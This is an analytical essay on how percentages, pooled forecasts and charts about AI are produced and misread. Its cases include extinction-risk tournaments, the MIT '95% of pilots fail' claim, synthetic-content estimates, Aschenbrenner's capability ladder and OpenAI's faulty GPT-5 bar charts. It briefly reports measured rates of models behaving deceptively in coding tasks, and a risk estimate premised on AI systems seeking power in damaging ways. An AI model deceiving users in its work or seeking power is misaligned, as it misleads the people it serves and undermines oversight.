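The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were very low. Even so, their numbers contained information that a word such as "unlikely" would have lost. This is good evidence that subjective probabilities are not always false precision.

The study by Friedman and colleagues is much weaker evidence about extinction. Participants made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the researchers say they can't tell from their data how precision relates to accuracy over several years. Participants also answered many questions and could learn from the results, but nobody can get such repeated feedback on forecasts of extinction.

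The results were mixed for low probabilities, where most extinction estimates lie. Rounding forecasts below about 14 percent made the superforecasters' scores worse. Across all participants, it made the average score 3.4 percent worse but the median result 0.5 percent better. People outside the top group may therefore add little accuracy by choosing between 1 and 5 percent, even on short-term questions. Philip Tetlock, who co-authored the study and helped run the 2022 tournament, writes with Lu and Mellers (2022) that the research on superforecasters was never meant to judge extreme risks. They designed it to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that would resolve quickly.

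### The 2025 accuracy check

The organizers of the 2022 tournament hoped that its short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions and sub-questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

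The two groups were also about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. The institute looked at three scores on AI benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. For the gold medal alone, superforecasters had given 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

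A forecaster can underestimate the pace of AI and still be right that it won't kill everyone, so the experts' 3 percent isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and at 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' figures were 2 and 6 percent. A superforecaster who now felt sure of AGI by 2070 would thus have reason to raise the estimate about fourfold, but would still be well below the experts.

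Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, by contrast favor the low estimates. The median extinction estimate was 0.24 percent among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts and 0.088 percent among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right, because the top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored well mainly by predicting each other, and they may just know how their colleagues think.

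More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The answer will help readers judge both groups' views on the pace of AI, but much less their views on extinction. All these forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their answers.

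### How pooling changes the headline

The way a publisher combines estimates can change the result as much as the choice of forecasters. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The mean is 17.2 percent and the median is 5. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 600^(1/5), or about 3.6 percent. Changing one person's answer affects the three results very differently:

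| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 17.2% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Lowest is 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 17.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Highest is 90% instead of 60% | 23.2% | 5% | 3.9% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest. If one of five respondents switches from one in a thousand to one in a million, the geometric mean falls by about three-quarters.

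The choice between median and mean also affects the tournament's headline figure. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, half gave at least 3 percent, and three-quarters gave at least 0.25 percent. If every expert had given the lowest estimate consistent with those figures, the mean would have been (12 + 3 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or about 3.8 percent. The actual mean was probably well above the published median of 3 percent.

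A dispute over "dissolving AI risk" is also about averages. It concerns estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps. Carlsmith, for example, gave 65 percent to sufficiently capable AI being developed by 2070, 80 percent to strong incentives for using it, 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to build, and 65 percent to some systems then seeking power in very damaging ways. Multiplying these gives a 13.5 percent probability of the damage, and multiplying by the probabilities of the remaining steps gives his overall estimate of 5 percent.

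Each of those inputs is uncertain, and one very small value can make the whole product small. titotal notes that if the errors are independent, the possible products tend to spread over many orders of magnitude. Most of them then lie below their mean. People who want to "dissolve" the risk conclude that the actual risk is probably low and that the mean is misleading.

Treating the five estimates above as equally likely shows what is right about this. They are then like five boxes that each hold 1,000 tickets, with 1, 10, 50, 200 and 600 losing tickets respectively. In three of the boxes, at most 5 percent of the tickets lose, so someone who picks a box at random will probably get a fairly safe one. But if that person draws a ticket without knowing which box it is, the chance of losing is 861 in 5,000, or 17.2 percent.

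"The risk is probably 5 percent or less" and "the chance of disaster is 17.2 percent" can both be true if the second figure is the mean of a range of possible probabilities. For a decision that can't wait, the mean is the right figure, and Friedman and colleagues likewise treat such a range as equivalent to its expected value. The argument for the lower figure matters more for research, because it shows how valuable it would be to find out which of the possible probabilities is correct.

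The steps may also be less independent than the multiplication assumes. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, after assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's likely mistake was to ignore the connection between stages, since a candidate who does unexpectedly well early will probably do well later. If AI that is hard to control in one way tends to be hard to control in others, multiplying separate guesses will understate the risk.

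Five forecasts shouldn't be treated as five equally likely worlds, however, because the forecaster who says 60 percent may just be wrong. A reader who thinks so should give that estimate less weight. Researchers can test which rule for combining forecasts works best only on questions with known answers. On the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Nobody can run that test for extinction, so publishers should print the individual estimates, or at least their range, beside any pooled figure.

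## Percentages repeated without their source

Most people come across a percentage in an article that copied it from another article, so few see the individual estimates behind a pooled figure, even when the publisher prints them beside it. Two of the most repeated figures about AI spread this way. One is that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots fail, and the other is that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026.

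### What the 95 percent counted

In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) studied how companies use generative AI. The report came from NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops ways for AI agents to work together online. From January to June 2025, the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

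The figure comes from a chart about task-specific tools, such as a contract-analysis program that a law firm buys or builds. Sixty percent of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had successfully implemented one. The remaining 95 percent includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. The 95 percent figure also excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 40 percent of organisations had implemented.

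The report describes the 5 percent differently elsewhere. According to its summary, 95 percent of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI, but two sentences later the 5 percent are "integrated AI pilots" that earn millions. Estrada (2025) used the pilots version in *MIT report*, the Fortune magazine article that made the figure famous. Fortune (2025) was still using that version in November, three months after critics objected.

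The definition of success also varies. A note under the chart counts a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or on profit and loss. According to the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators, and the authors measured the financial return six months after the pilot. A tool that staff praise but nobody measures would therefore count as a success only under the first definition.

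The timing of the research lowered the success rate. Challapally and colleagues found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation. A large company that started a pilot in October 2024 would typically still have been working on it when the research ended in June 2025, so it would have counted among the 95 percent. They acknowledge that a six-month period may be too short and may understate success.

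The MIT researchers had a more direct way to find out about returns. They asked interviewees whether their organisation had observed a measurable return from any generative AI deployment. *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* points out that they never published the answers.

### A different denominator

The denominator of a percentage is the group it is a share of. Dividing the chart's figures by one another gives the success rate for three different groups:

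| Success rate among | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 5% | 40% |
| Those that investigated the tool | 8% | 50% |
| Those that ran a pilot | 25% | 80% |

The last row gives the failure rate among pilots of task-specific tools as 75 percent, which is high but well below 95 percent. All organisations are the right denominator for measuring how widespread successful custom AI was in early 2025. Challapally and colleagues switched denominators, giving custom tools a 95 percent failure rate among all organisations and then, just afterwards, chatbots a success rate of about 83 percent among pilots.

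The 25 percent is no more precise than the original figure. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the chart is based on the 52 interviews alone. In that case, the 5 percent represents two or three organisations, and about ten ran a pilot. If three succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 1 to 16 percent among all organisations and about 7 to 65 percent among those that ran a pilot.

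### Critics and defenders

Few reporters could check any of this at first. Sanders writes in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines* that the report could not be found when Estrada's article appeared on 18 August, and that the research team didn't respond to a request through its online form. Within days, nervous investors were selling technology shares. Kahn (2025) writes in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the supposed reasons were the report and a remark by Sam Altman about a bubble.

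Wiblin mainly objects to the denominator. He also points out that all four authors work on AI agents, which the report recommends as the remedy for failing pilots, and that the report recommends NANDA by name. Kahn noticed the same incentive but saw no sign that it had skewed the results. Wiblin overcorrects when he concludes that a quarter of custom applications quickly turn a profit, because productivity gains also counted as success in the chart, and a user's remark was enough evidence.

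Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, objected that the authors don't explain how they arrived at 95 percent, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) reports that he called on them to release the data or retract the report.

In *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, Penn defends the study against its readers, stressing that the 5 percent covers only custom tools during a short study period and that many more companies had deployed general ones. He is right about the scope, but he also describes the figure as the share of *projects* that got past the pilot stage, which again uses the wrong denominator.

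The authors' defence is mostly the cautions in their report, where they call the chart's figures "directionally accurate" and warn that definitions of success may differ between organisations. Two authors, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, didn't answer later written questions about the method. In December 2025 an MIT spokesperson described the report as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work".

Kahn thought the result was in line with earlier surveys. He reports that the consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots failed to reach production, and that S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots. The NANDA figure comparable to Capgemini's 88 percent is 75 percent, not 95. The two surveys also seem to count different things, since a pilot still running after a year would count toward Capgemini's figure but not S&P Global's.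 Kahn gives no sample size or definition for either survey, so both are weak evidence for NANDA's figure.

### From "some experts" to Europol

The figure for online content has even less support. *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, cites "experts" for an estimate that "as much as 90 %" of online content may be synthetic by 2026. It defines synthetic media as media generated or manipulated with AI.

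The footnote for the estimate cites only a 2020 book by the consultant Nina Schick, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, without a page number. A reader could easily assume that the estimate came from the more than 80 law enforcement experts who took part in Europol's workshops.

In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, Schick attributed the number to "some experts" she had talked to, who thought that up to 90 percent of *audiovisual* content online would be synthetic by the end of the decade. She called this "a really punchy stat" and said that the direction of travel was clear. Neither Schick in that interview nor Europol in its report named the experts or mentioned a calculation or dataset.

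It isn't clear how the end of the decade became 2026. Riva Media's speaker biography, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives her book's prediction as over 90 percent by 2030. In a 2021 interview with Schick, *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, Schaefer mentioned an expert in the book who expected the change within three to five years, and Schick answered that experts disagreed about the timing. Five years from that interview would be 2026, so Europol may have used the earlier estimate.

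Later writers stated the claim more firmly. Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted Europol's sentence accurately, but under a headline in which 90 percent of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". O'Reilly's book chapter *The Impact of Synthetic Content* presents the figure as Europol's own prediction.

| Version | Share | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick, quoting "some experts" | Up to 90% | Audiovisual content online | End of the decade |
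| Riva Media | Over 90% | Online content | 2030 |
| Europol | As much as 90%, "may be" | Online content | 2026 |
| Harrison's headline | 90%, "will be" | Online content | 2026 |

The changes also affect whether anyone can check the prediction. Only a share above 90 percent could contradict "as much as 90 percent may be." The headline's version is easier to prove wrong, and the date it gives has arrived.

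### How much of the web AI writes

The closest measurement comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies get found in search engines. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that 49.9 percent of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were written mainly by AI. The share had reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 48 percent after two years. It has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025.

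Graphite drew 55,400 articles at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Each had at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. Three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, classified every article, and Graphite averaged the three results for each quarter.

To measure how often the detectors mistake human writing for AI, Graphite ran them on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. The false positive rates were between 1.4 and 1.8 percent. To measure how often they miss AI writing, Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each. The average false negative rates were between 0.07 and 2 percent, though Copyleaks missed 4.9 percent of the articles by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

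This was an improvement on Graphite's first study, from October 2025, which used a single detector called Surfer. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives Surfer's false positive rate as 4.2 percent and its false negative rate as 0.6 percent. At that false positive rate, Surfer would label 4.2 percent of a collection as AI-written even if it contained no AI writing. The newer estimates are 3.3 percentage points lower on average.

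The error rates make it possible to correct the estimate. If *t* is the true share of AI articles, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the share of AI articles that the detectors miss, then

observed share = *t* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*) × *f*

At the detectors' average false positive rate (*f* = 1.7 percent) and miss rate (*m* = 1.1 percent), the two errors nearly cancel, so an observed share of 49.9 percent implies a true share of 49.6 percent. For the true share to be 90 percent, the detectors would have to miss about 45 percent of all AI articles.

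If the detectors Graphite used miss a fifth of the AI articles on the web, the true share of AI articles is about 62 percent. The detectors missed a far smaller share in Graphite's test, but the test was easy because models wrote each article from a short summary and nobody edited the result. Many publishers have a person rewrite an AI draft, and Graphite didn't test the detectors on such articles. The plateau is also less certain than the level in any one quarter, because a growing share of edited or harder-to-detect text would look the same as a halt in growth. Graphite attributes the plateau to publishers finding that AI articles did badly in search.

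The choice of articles matters at least as much as the detectors:

- Graphite measured new articles, and the web also contains everything that people published earlier. If publishers had put out equally many articles in every quarter since January 2020, AI would have written only about a fifth of the total by March 2026.
- An article that nobody reads counts as much as one with a million readers. UTS (2026), an Australian university whose page still cites Europol's report, also cites Graphite's separate finding that people wrote 86 percent of the articles ranking in Google search.
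- Many sites with paywalls block Common Crawl. Futurism's *Flood Watch* notes that their articles are almost certainly human-written, so the sample may understate the human share.
- The sample has no videos, images or social media posts.

For written articles, the prediction of 90 percent by 2026 was much too high, unless one also counts every text that a person wrote with some help from AI. Graphite's data can't be used to test the prediction by Schick's experts, which was about audiovisual content by about 2030.

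### Tracing a figure to its origin

Another number from the NANDA report is the success rate of AI tools bought from specialised vendors. Estrada gave it as about 67 percent and wrote that tools companies build themselves succeed "only one-third as often". Kahn repeated both claims three days later.

Checking a repeated percentage starts with its earliest statement, which here is the report that both articles name. Challapally and colleagues write that bought tools reached deployment about 67 percent of the time and internally built ones about 33 percent of the time. Internal tools therefore reached deployment about half as often as bought ones; one-third as often would be about 22 percent.

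The next step is to read the definition. The 67 and 33 percent are rates of reaching "deployment", and they can't be success rates as defined in the famous chart. If they were, and every pilot used either a bought or a built tool, the overall success rate would be between 33 and 67 percent, but the chart's rate for pilots of task-specific tools is 25 percent.

The denominator also needs checking. A table in the report shows nearly the same numbers, 66 and 33 percent, under the heading "% of Deployments". On that reading, two-thirds of the tools in use were bought, which doesn't by itself show how often bought tools succeed. Suppose companies deployed 20 bought tools and 10 built ones. If they had tried 30 of each, the success rates would be 67 and 33 percent, but if they had tried 100 bought tools and 20 built ones, the rates would be 20 and 50 percent, and building would be the better choice.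 The authors say they saw far more attempts to build than to buy, which favours buying, but they also say they lack precise data on the number of attempts.

It helps to count only independent sources. Estrada and Kahn are one source for the 67 percent, because both took it from the same report. You can often tell from mistakes who copied from whom. Estrada gave the size of the study as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees. Kahn gave the same numbers, and according to Wiblin, so did Forbes and Harvard Business Review. None of them can have taken those numbers from the report, which gives 52 and 153.

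## Charts that are not drawn from data

Some widely shared charts about AI have an axis with no unit, whereas a widely repeated percentage usually began as a count, or at least a guess about something countable. Most of these charts show intelligence on a single scale, with an ant or a mouse near the bottom, then a chimpanzee or a child, then an ordinary adult and Einstein. A steepening curve shows AI passing them all.

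### Hand-picked milestones

Tim Urban made this picture popular in 2015 on his blog, Wait But Why. He drew the curve without data, to explain an idea. An earlier chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, had a real quantity on its vertical axis, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy. Kurzweil then marked the heights at which a computer would match the brain of an insect, a mouse and a human. He based those heights on estimates of how much computing a brain does, and researchers' estimates still differ by several factors of ten.

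Another of Kurzweil's charts plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It shows how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which suggests that change has been speeding up for billions of years. Critics objected that Kurzweil had chosen the milestones by hand.

The objection is serious because this kind of chart easily produces a straight line. If someone picks events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago, the gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, and the points lie exactly on a line, whatever the events were. People know more about recent history, so they tend to list more events from it. Kurzweil replied by plotting lists from fifteen other sources, with a similar result. That answers the suspicion that he tailored his list, but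 the other lists favour recent events too.

### The "Situational Awareness" chart

The best-known recent ladder is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It appears in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. The vertical axis shows effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) on a logarithmic scale. Alongside it, Aschenbrenner puts human labels:

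| Model | Computing power for training | Label | Grounds for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ operations | Preschooler | Writes a few plausible sentences, can barely count to five |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ operations | Elementary schooler | Writes coherent paragraphs, does very basic arithmetic |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ operations | Smart high schooler | Beats most high schoolers on exams, writes and debugs code |
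| Models of 2027 | About 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute | AI researcher or engineer | Another jump of the same size |

The compute figures for the three existing models are Epoch AI's public estimates, which anyone can check. Over about fifteen years, the computing power behind leading models grew by roughly half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. Aschenbrenner adds another half an order of magnitude a year for better algorithms. He bases this on studies of image recognition and language modelling that measured the yearly fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. He notes that the language estimate is less certain and misses some recent gains, because the leading companies have stopped publishing these details.

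Together the two trends multiply effective compute by ten each year. At that rate, it would grow 10,000-fold in four years, but the essay's headline figure is 100,000-fold in four years. The forecast period explains part of the difference, because it runs to the end of 2027, nearly five years after GPT-4's release, which would give about 56,000-fold growth. Readers can find this discrepancy because the essay states the rates. It matters little, since a factor of ten is only one year's growth.

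The labels are much harder to check, because no single test produced them. GPT-2's label rests on samples of its writing, one of them the best of ten tries, and GPT-4's rests largely on exams. Aschenbrenner himself calls comparing AI with human intelligence "difficult and flawed". Judging the models on a different ability would move a label a long way. For example, he estimates elsewhere in the essay that models could think coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes, whereas a smart high schooler can spend weeks on a project. METR's time horizons also differ widely between kinds of work, so one model can fit several labels.

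### How the line lends authority to the labels

Aschenbrenner places each label at the height of its model, so the spacing between labels comes from the compute estimates. This makes the step from preschooler to smart high schooler look like a measured distance, and the AI researcher label sits about the same distance above GPT-4, in 2027. He writes that finding this plausible "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", but the straight line shows effective compute. Nobody can say whether ability also rises in a straight line, because the labels don't measure it in any unit.

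The chart could label the three models a phrasebook, a textbook and an encyclopedia, and the next step up a library, without changing any of the compute estimates. It could also place an AI researcher ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4 instead of five. At one order of magnitude a year, the date would then be 2033, which fits the compute estimates equally well.

The essay also uses the labels to support a rate, putting AI progress at roughly three times the pace of child development. Dividing the twelve or so years between preschool and the end of high school by the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 gives about three. The four years come from actual dates, but the twelve come entirely from the author's choice of labels.

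Readers can easily repeat a chart's measured and judged parts with equal confidence. For example, The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* lists both the growth in compute and the matching jump in ability as things "we have good reason to expect".

Aschenbrenner does have an argument for linking effective compute to ability. Models have improved steadily with effective compute on many benchmarks, and people who doubted this progress have often been wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in mid-2022, far above what professional forecasters had expected. This is good evidence that more compute would bring more ability, but it doesn't show how much more compute a model would need to go from a high schooler's ability to a researcher's.

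### Teaching an idea or stating a hypothesis

People usually defend ladder charts as teaching tools. Urban's curve quickly conveys the idea that human intelligence may not be a ceiling, and that AI could go from the level of a dull person to that of a genius in a short time.

The chart's critics say AI is too uneven to place on a single scale of intelligence, since a model can write good code and fail at things a child finds easy. Animals don't fit well on one either, because a chimpanzee would beat most people at picking a route through the treetops. Defenders can reply that if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within a few years, the unevenness won't matter much to the overall picture. That is a reasonable defense of the curve's shape, but it doesn't support any particular date.

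Aschenbrenner's chart also states a hypothesis, which makes it more useful than Urban's. He gives a year and defines the chart's top level as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, so the forecast can be shown to be wrong. He captioned the chart "rough estimates" and warned that the error bars are large and that progress could stall for lack of training data. This is more candid than the *AI 2027* graph, which looked like its model's output but wasn't, although readers who see Aschenbrenner's chart without the caption may not realize the estimates are rough.

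By mid-2026, two years after publication, Aschenbrenner's forecasts had done fairly well. Investment in AI had exceeded his projections, and effective compute had grown at roughly the pace he expected. The ladder itself included his prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and models' results on tests of professional work broadly supported it.

His clearest mistake was expecting open models, which anyone can download, to have a much harder time competing. The best were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary models. The mistake is less clear if he meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, because they had.

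His forecasts of an AI researcher by 2027 and of a US government project to build AGI were still unresolved, and his superintelligence forecasts weren't yet due. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which makes the AI researcher forecast look more plausible than it did in mid-2026.

If AI is doing researchers' work by the end of 2027, people should take Aschenbrenner's judgement more seriously, but his chart would still not be a measurement. It leaves out what he calls "unhobbling", which includes giving models tools and letting them reason step by step, and he thinks those gains are roughly as large as those from computing power. AI that can do this work could therefore arrive on time because of gains that aren't on the chart's axis, in which case the result wouldn't show whether five orders of magnitude was the right distance.

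### Bars that contradicted their numbers

A chart can have good data but not be drawn from them. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream that included bar charts comparing it with older models. One showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. According to Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), GPT-5 scored 52.8 percent without extended reasoning and 74.9 percent with it, compared with 69.1 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 30.8 percent for GPT-4o.

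FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that the bar for o3's score of 69.1 was exactly as tall as the bar for GPT-4o's score of 30.8, when it should have been more than twice as tall. The part of GPT-5's bar that represented 52.8 was also taller than o3's bar. If the bars for GPT-5 and GPT-4o were to scale, GPT-5's score appeared to be 2.4 times as high as o3's, although the printed numbers put it 8 percent higher.

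Another chart showed how often models behaved deceptively in coding tasks, where lower is better. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0 but was shorter than o3's, which was labelled 47.4. OpenAI's Sam Altman explained on Reddit that one slide had the right numbers but the wrong bars, while "on another slide we screwed up numbers", as quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's deception rate as 16.5 percent, so the label was wrong and the shorter bar correctly showed GPT-5 as less deceptive than o3. Tech.co had assumed the bar was wrong and wrote that the chart made GPT-5 look less deceptive than it was.

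Kellogg, who shared the SWE-bench chart on the day of the launch, noted that OpenAI had already fixed it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* complained that the attempted fixes raised further questions.

Viewers could catch these errors only because OpenAI had given each score twice, as a bar height and as a number. Without the numbers, the SWE-bench chart would have looked like an ordinary chart of a large lead. Viewers could tell from the mismatch that something was wrong, but not whether to believe the bar or the number, as Tech.co's mistake shows. They also couldn't have caught a faulty test this way, because the bar and the number would have agreed on the wrong score. A ladder chart gives readers even less to compare, because "smart high schooler" has a height but no number to check it against.

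### Do empty charts persuade?

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, then at Cornell University, tested in 2014 whether a chart makes a claim more convincing even when it adds no information. Tal describes the experiments in *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In one, 61 people recruited online read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of colds from 87 to 47 percent. Half of them also saw a bar chart of those two numbers. Of the people who saw the chart, 97 percent said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68 percent of those who read only the text. The chart group also rated the drug more effective, at 6.83 against 6.12 on a nine-point scale.

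Tal's article reports a test statistic of −0.21 for the difference in ratings, with a probability of 0.04. These can't both be right, since a statistic of −0.21 would give a probability of about 0.83. He probably meant −2.1, which gives 0.04. As with OpenAI's bars, a reader can spot the error because the article prints two figures that should agree.

The other experiments had similar results. Among 56 Cornell students, those who saw a chart rated the drug 5.75 on average, compared with 4.66 for the others. The effect was stronger among students who said they believed in science. Starting the vertical axis at 50 percent instead of zero made no difference. In a third experiment, 57 visitors to a shopping mall read about an anti-inflammatory drug. Those who saw its chemical formula expected it to work for about six hours, compared with about four for those who did not see it. Tal and Wansink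 concluded that graphs and formulas persuade because people associate them with science.

These samples were small for such a broad conclusion. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, note that the 97 and 68 percent came from one "no" among 29 people and ten among 31. They also suspected that the chart had helped people understand how well the drug worked, which would explain the difference. Tal and Wansink tried to rule this out by asking the students, half an hour later, by what percentage the drug reduced illness. But the answer, 20, was the only round number in the text, so people could remember it without understanding it.

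Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications with 623 people in total. They kept the original text, charts and questions about the drug, and added a better test of understanding. Participants estimated how many of 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold would still catch one after taking the drug. The best answer, using the numbers from Tal and Wansink's first experiment, is 11, because 47/87 × 20 ≈ 10.8.

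| Replication | Participants | Chart's effect on belief in the drug | Error in understanding, compared with text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, international | None found | 0.65 times (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164, international | None found | 0.91 times (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176, international | None found | 0.78 times (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4 | 160, United States | Negative | 0.97 times (0.69 to 1.42) |

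In the first replication, 87 percent of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 90 percent of those who didn't see it. In the last, the chart made people more sceptical. Dragicevic and Jansen guess that a bar labelled "Control" may have reminded people that the numbers came from a trial and needed caution. Together, the experiments suggest that the chart helped people understand the results slightly better but didn't persuade them more. Only the first gave clear evidence of better understanding, and its text spelled out every number in words, which may have given the chart an advantage.

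The replications are stronger evidence than the original because they were larger and the researchers had expected the effect to appear, but they don't show why it didn't. The results differed most among people who saw no chart, who rated the drug about 6.5 in the second replication, compared with 4.7 in the original. The chemical formula remains untested, since Dragicevic and Jansen studied only the charts.

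FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists their paper as the only attempt to repeat the study and records the attempt as failed. By late 2018, journals had retracted 13 of Wansink's papers and corrected 15, according to The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false*.

As of March 2018, the chart study was not among the retracted papers. Tal told Discover (*Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, 2018) that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of its datasets and got the same results. The reanalysis gives some protection against errors in the analysis, but it can't show whether new participants would respond the same way.

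Dragicevic and Jansen still cite separate research showing that distorted charts mislead people, and OpenAI's bars carry that risk. The drug chart was accurate and only repeated two numbers from the text, but a ladder chart adds a claim that isn't in the data, so it can mislead people even if charts have no special power to persuade.

The evidence for equations is a little better. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate, from 0 to 100, the research in two published abstracts. One was about food sharing among islanders who fish and hunt turtles, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. For each person, Eriksson picked one abstract at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper. The sentence presented a mathematical model with an equation that made no sense in the context.

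The extra sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 8. The effect depended on people's training:

| Field of degree | Participants | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

People who had read more than a hundred research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read ten to a hundred. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training can't judge an equation and are too impressed by it, but he didn't test that explanation.

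The experiment also did not test an extra sentence without an equation, so some participants may have given credit for the claim that the researchers had developed a model, which would be reasonable if it were true. There seems to be no direct replication. The average effect was only about a fifth of the usual spread between people's responses.

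## Forecasts that have come due

Once a forecast's date has passed, readers can compare the forecast with what happened, if its wording makes clear what to look for. Dario Amodei's prediction about code had a date and came from someone in a good position to know, but people still disagree about whether it came true.

In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei answers a question about jobs by saying that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He adds that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He says programmers would still decide what an app is for, make the main design choices and judge whether a design is secure.

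He didn't say whose code he meant, which could be Anthropic's or that of professional programmers everywhere. He gave no unit either, and the choice of unit can reverse the answer. If people make a hundred one-line fixes and AI adds one file of 10,000 lines, AI has written 99 percent of the lines but made 1 percent of the changes. He also didn't say whether to count code that someone runs once and throws away.

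### Verdicts in autumn 2025

The six months ended on 10 September 2025. That month Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East left out that qualification in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

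Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives the most careful assessment of Amodei's prediction, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The Information asked Claude to assess the prediction for the industry as a whole, and Claude cited various surveys and gave it an F.

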